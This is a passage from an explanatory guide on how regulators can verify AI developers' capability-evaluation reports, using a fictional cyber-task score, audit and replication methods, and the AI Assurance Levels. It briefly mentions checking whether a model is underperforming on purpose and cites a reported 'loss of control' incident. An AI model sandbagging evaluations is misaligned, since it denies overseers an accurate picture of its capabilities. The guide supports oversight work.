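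Voluntary checks can still lead to changes, though he is right that they guarantee nothing. OpenAI says it acted on the pilot's findings, and in 2025 it adopted about half of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss. Published findings can also reach people with more power than the evaluator, such as officials, who can make much less use of a finding that stays in a private report. When California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

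Legal power is also of little use to a regulator that can't find the faults. New York City's department had a law to enforce and still missed most of the potential breaches. A regulator with few experts could hire evaluators to find faults and use its own authority to order corrections. In the fictional case, the evaluator would report the 24 crashes, the regulator would order the developer to repeat those tasks before release, and the evaluator would return to watch the reruns.

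## Choosing and combining the two checks

The fictional developer's regulator has now seen a records audit and a rerun, and it learned things from each that it couldn't have learned from the other. Most regulators will have to choose which check to do first, and the choice depends mainly on which of the seven links in the developer's report they doubt.

### What each check can establish

In the table, "establishes" means a competent checker with full access can settle the point. "Suggests" means she can find evidence but can't rule out other explanations. The last row is often what a regulator most wants to know, though it isn't one of the seven links.

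| | Records audit | Management-system audit | Replication | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test measures the ability | Suggests | Not reached | Not reached | Suggests |
| The tested checkpoint is the one at issue | Establishes | Not reached | Suggests | Not reached |
| Elicitation was adequate | Suggests | Not reached | Not reached | Suggests |
| The runs happened as described | Establishes | Suggests | Suggests | Not reached |
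| The score is correct and complete | Establishes | Not reached | Suggests | Not reached |
| The conclusion follows | Suggests | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| The company acted on it | Establishes | Suggests | Not reached | Suggests, if it covers the safeguards |
| The model can do more than the developer reported | Suggests | Not reached | Establishes | Establishes |

A records audit can settle four of the links, but only if the records are genuine. The auditor should read "establishes" in that column as "suggests" until she has compared the logs with something the evaluation team didn't write, such as the payment records for computing time.

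A checker can show that the tasks or the elicitation fell short by finding a broken task or by getting a higher score with more attempts. But no check can establish that the tasks measure the right ability or that the elicitation was good enough. If a checker looks hard and finds no problem, that is some reassurance, though another checker might still find one.

### A decision procedure

A regulator can work through five questions in this order.

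1. Which link is in doubt? If the doubt is about the count, the checkpoint or missing runs, it should audit the records. If it suspects poor elicitation, it needs a fresh test. If it has no particular doubt, an auditor can read a random sample of transcripts, which is cheap and may well produce one.

2. How close is the result to the threshold? The Frontier Model Forum thinks a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far below a threshold, while one near or over it might also need tests with independent methods. If the developer itself reports a score over the threshold, a recount matters less than finding out whether the promised safeguards work.

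3. Could anyone outside repeat the test? A replication needs a nearly identical model and full documentation, down to the prompts and scoring rules, and the Forum says these are often difficult to get. If nobody outside has the equipment or skill, the regulator can audit how the developer did the work and have someone test the resulting model, as METR and SecureBio did with gpt-oss.

4. How much time remains before release? In a few days, an auditor can recount one score and read some of the failed transcripts. A replication takes longer because someone has to install the harness and run it several times, and a fresh test also needs new tasks unless the regulator keeps a stock of them. If the developer hasn't run its evaluation yet, the best use of the time is to review the test plan while the developer can still change it.

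5. How far does the regulator trust the developer? If it thinks the developer honest but careless, it can work from the developer's files and use the model it supplies. If it suspects deception, it needs evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as interviews with junior staff and a test of the released model through an ordinary customer account.

For the fictional report, the doubt was about how the runs went, the score was nine points below the threshold, and the developer could hand over its harness. These are reasons to do a records audit first and then a replication. That order also helps the tester, who will start with the developer's result on every task and already know about the crashes.

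The regulator should test without waiting for the records if the release is days away and the possible harm is severe, if the developer is slow to produce its logs or has deleted them, or if no log could answer the question, such as what the model would do with a better harness. The law may not always allow this. For example, the European Commission must request records first when it tests on the compliance ground. A regulator that tests first should still ask for a hash of the logs on the first day, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed while the test is running.

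### The four AI Assurance Levels

Trust is the hardest of the five answers to define precisely. Brundage and colleagues offer a scale for it in their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit by how much the auditors can verify for themselves. The levels apply to audits of a company's safety and security in general, which cover much more than one reported score.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditors still assume | Feasible (estimate from January 2026) |
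|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | That what the company tells them is largely true | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the internals of key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use, and interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
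| 3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company's computers, and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

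At level 1, auditors mostly run a fresh test using their own private tasks. They also read the documents they receive, but they don't trace results back to logs. They might have found that the fictional model scored above 41% on their own cyber tasks, but they would have had no way to learn about the 24 crashes.

Level 2 combines the two checks. The auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations to confirm that staff ran them as described, and they read release checklists and decision records to compare practice with policy. They also look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, and verify that the systems they examine are the ones in use. If their sample had included the cyber evaluation, they would probably have found both the crashes and the higher score. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit at this level can detect negligence and selective reporting of good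 results, but not problems in areas the auditors didn't sample.

By level 3, the auditors watch training runs and releases as they happen instead of waiting for a finished report. Their records of computing use are complete enough to reveal any large run that the company failed to mention. Someone other than the company must pay them. At level 4, several independently chosen teams also inspect the equipment used for the checks, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. The paper proposes this for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

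Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as the minimum for all leading developers and level 2 audits as a near-term goal for the most advanced. No auditor seems to have publicly claimed a level 2 audit since that recommendation. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI come fairly close to level 2 in time and access, but Apollo will not repeat OpenAI's capability tests.

A regulator with a question about one score can audit the records of that evaluation and then replicate it, without commissioning a whole level. This gives roughly the depth of level 2 on a single point, for much less than the paper's very loose estimate of $1 million or more for a full audit.

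### Objections to the levels

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl objects to any market in which AI companies pay the auditors who approve them. Scholl's main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank went to a competitor that would. Government certification of the agencies didn't prevent this. Scholl was criticizing a proposal for licensed private verifiers, not the assurance levels, but a company could shop for a lenient level 1 auditor in the same way.

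Brundage and colleagues share the worry and would like auditors to stop depending on their clients for money. But they require outside payment only at level 3, which nobody can yet carry out, so their proposal doesn't protect the audits that companies can buy now. Assigning auditors at random would help at any level. Scholl replies that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. That is a fair objection to a scheme that relies on competition, but a regulator checking whether a model solved 82 tasks needs accuracy more than innovation. Random assignment was one of the changes that together greatly reduced false readings in Gujarat.

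A grade is also easy to misread. The levels describe how confident the auditors are, not how safe the company is, and an auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company could also advertise a level 1 audit of its best-behaved product while using a riskier model internally. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. She heads Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system, so she has an interest in how people regard audits, but here she is warning against overselling her own product. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than people.

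Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level, its scope, and what it excluded and why. This would help people who read the report, but probably not those who see only the grade in an advertisement.

It is also unclear how much better each level is at catching faults. The paper defines the levels by access, time and method, and its lists of what each can detect are predictions from reasoning, not measurements. It calls the levels "preliminary sketches" and suggests having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match. It would also be useful to plant known faults in an evaluation, such as 24 crashes, and count how many teams at each level find them.

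Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including Apollo Research and Transluce. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, a think tank that says it isn't looking for corporate audit clients (Fortune, 2026).

### Writing the finding

The fictional regulator now has to put the results of the audit and the rerun into a finding. It could write:

The developer reported that its model solved 82 of 200 cyber tasks (41%) and concluded that the model was below its 50% threshold. The regulator's auditor recounted the logs and also found 82 solved tasks. In 24 of the other tasks, the developer's harness lost its connection to the practice computer. The developer counted these tasks as failures and did not mention the crashes in its report. The regulator's tester then ran the same 200 tasks once, with the same harness and version of the model. The model solved 108 (54%),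 including 16 of the 24 that had crashed. The 95% interval is 47% to 61% if the tasks are a sample of similar ones, so neither the developer nor the regulator has shown whether the model is above or below the threshold. The regulator did not assess how well these tasks represent real attacks or test the developer's other models.

The third paragraph states the decision, and it works because it treats the two claims about the threshold separately. The developer's claim that the model was below 50% is no longer supported, but one run isn't enough evidence that the model is at or above 50%.

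The regulator can't write that the model "exceeds the threshold", because the interval includes scores below 50%. It also can't say that the developer hid the model's ability. The logs show that the connection dropped and nobody repeated the tasks, which could have been carelessness. If the test plan required staff to repeat crashed tasks, the regulator can add that staff broke the plan.

It should also avoid the soft phrases that auditors often use. "The regulator found no evidence that the model has reached the threshold" would be false, because 108 solved tasks are some evidence. Even when such a sentence is true, how much it tells readers depends on how thorough the search was. In the paper's sample conclusion for level 1, a three-week evaluation through an API "found no evidence" of a reliable ability to assist with novel cyberattacks. That statement would be misleading without the length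 of the evaluation and the type of access, which a company quoting it will be tempted to leave out.

### The step that would decide it

The next step is to check what the 50% refers to in the developer's policy. If the policy means that any complete run with 100 solved tasks triggers the safeguards, the rerun has already triggered them, and the margin of error doesn't matter.

If it means the model's average on these 200 tasks, four more runs should be enough to answer the question, unless the average falls to about 51%.

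If the 50% stands for a general ability to carry out attacks, the tester needs new tasks. She would need about 600 independent tasks to distinguish a true rate of 54% from 50% if the measured score came out at exactly 54%, and about 1,200 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few regulators could produce that many good tasks before a release.

The developer could complete the original evaluation by repeating the 24 crashed tasks, but the new total would probably be too close to 100 to decide the question.

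The regulator therefore needs a rule for what happens while the answer is uncertain, and should publish it before any developer knows how the rule will affect it. A sensible rule is to treat the threshold as reached if the interval includes it, until the developer shows otherwise. This will sometimes impose unnecessary safeguards, but the developer can remove them later and is better placed than the regulator to pay for more tests. A regulator without the power to impose safeguards can still publish the finding.

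### The developer's reply

The developer should see the draft before publication and have a fixed time to respond. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and answer preliminary conclusions at set points in the process, with any objections included in the final record. They would send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

How the regulator responds should depend on the kind of objection. If the developer says the harness crashed on 23 tasks, not 24, the auditor checks the logs and corrects the number if necessary. If the developer blames a setting, such as a longer time limit, the tester can rerun the affected tasks. But if the developer argues that the 24 crashes should count as failures because real attackers also lose their connections, no test will settle the disagreement. The regulator should print that argument beside its own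 view, which might be that a real attacker would reconnect.

The developer may also send new results, reporting, for example, that it repeated the 24 tasks and the model solved only nine, for a total of 91. The regulator should ask how many times the developer repeated them, because a company that can try ten times and submit the lowest score will usually get a result that suits it. It is better to agree on a single repeat in advance and have the tester watch.

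The developer might respond by asking the regulator to limit the finding to the recount, which would leave a published statement that the count of 82 was correct. Desai argues that an evaluator must be able to stand by the evidence when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow its scope. If the developer refuses without good reason to provide something the auditor needs, such as the dated test plan, Brundage and colleagues think she should draw an adverse inference, as auditors do in other fields. In this example, she could assume that the plan doesn't help the developer's case.

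### When the finding lapses

The recount in the finding describes a past event, so it will still be true in ten years, but the 54% applies to one version of the model with one harness and could be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list, with each conclusion, the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the changes that would require a new assessment. They suggest checking slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and reviewing releases and training runs as they occur.

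For the fictional model, the regulator could state that the test result applies to the tested version and the release made from it, and that it needs a new test if the developer

- trains the model further
- gives customers new tools, or much larger computing limits, that could help with cyberattacks
- removes or weakens a safeguard that the finding relied on.

It should also set an expiry date, perhaps six months away, because a result can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Someone outside the company may publish a better harness, and GPT-6 Astra's scores show how much the harness can affect a result.

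A favourable finding should lapse when the model changes, but an unfavourable one should carry over to later versions until a new test gives a reason to drop it. Otherwise, the fictional developer could train its model for one more day and say that the regulator's doubts concerned an old version.

The regulator can't repeat everything after each small update, and Brundage and colleagues warn auditors not to overreact to changes. They also acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should count. A quick test of 40 of the 200 tasks would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so it would detect only a large change. Because this model is so close to its threshold, a new checkpoint needs the full 200 tasks.

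Expired findings are worth keeping because a later auditor can use them to see whether the developer's harness has crashed before. California's registered auditors will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.
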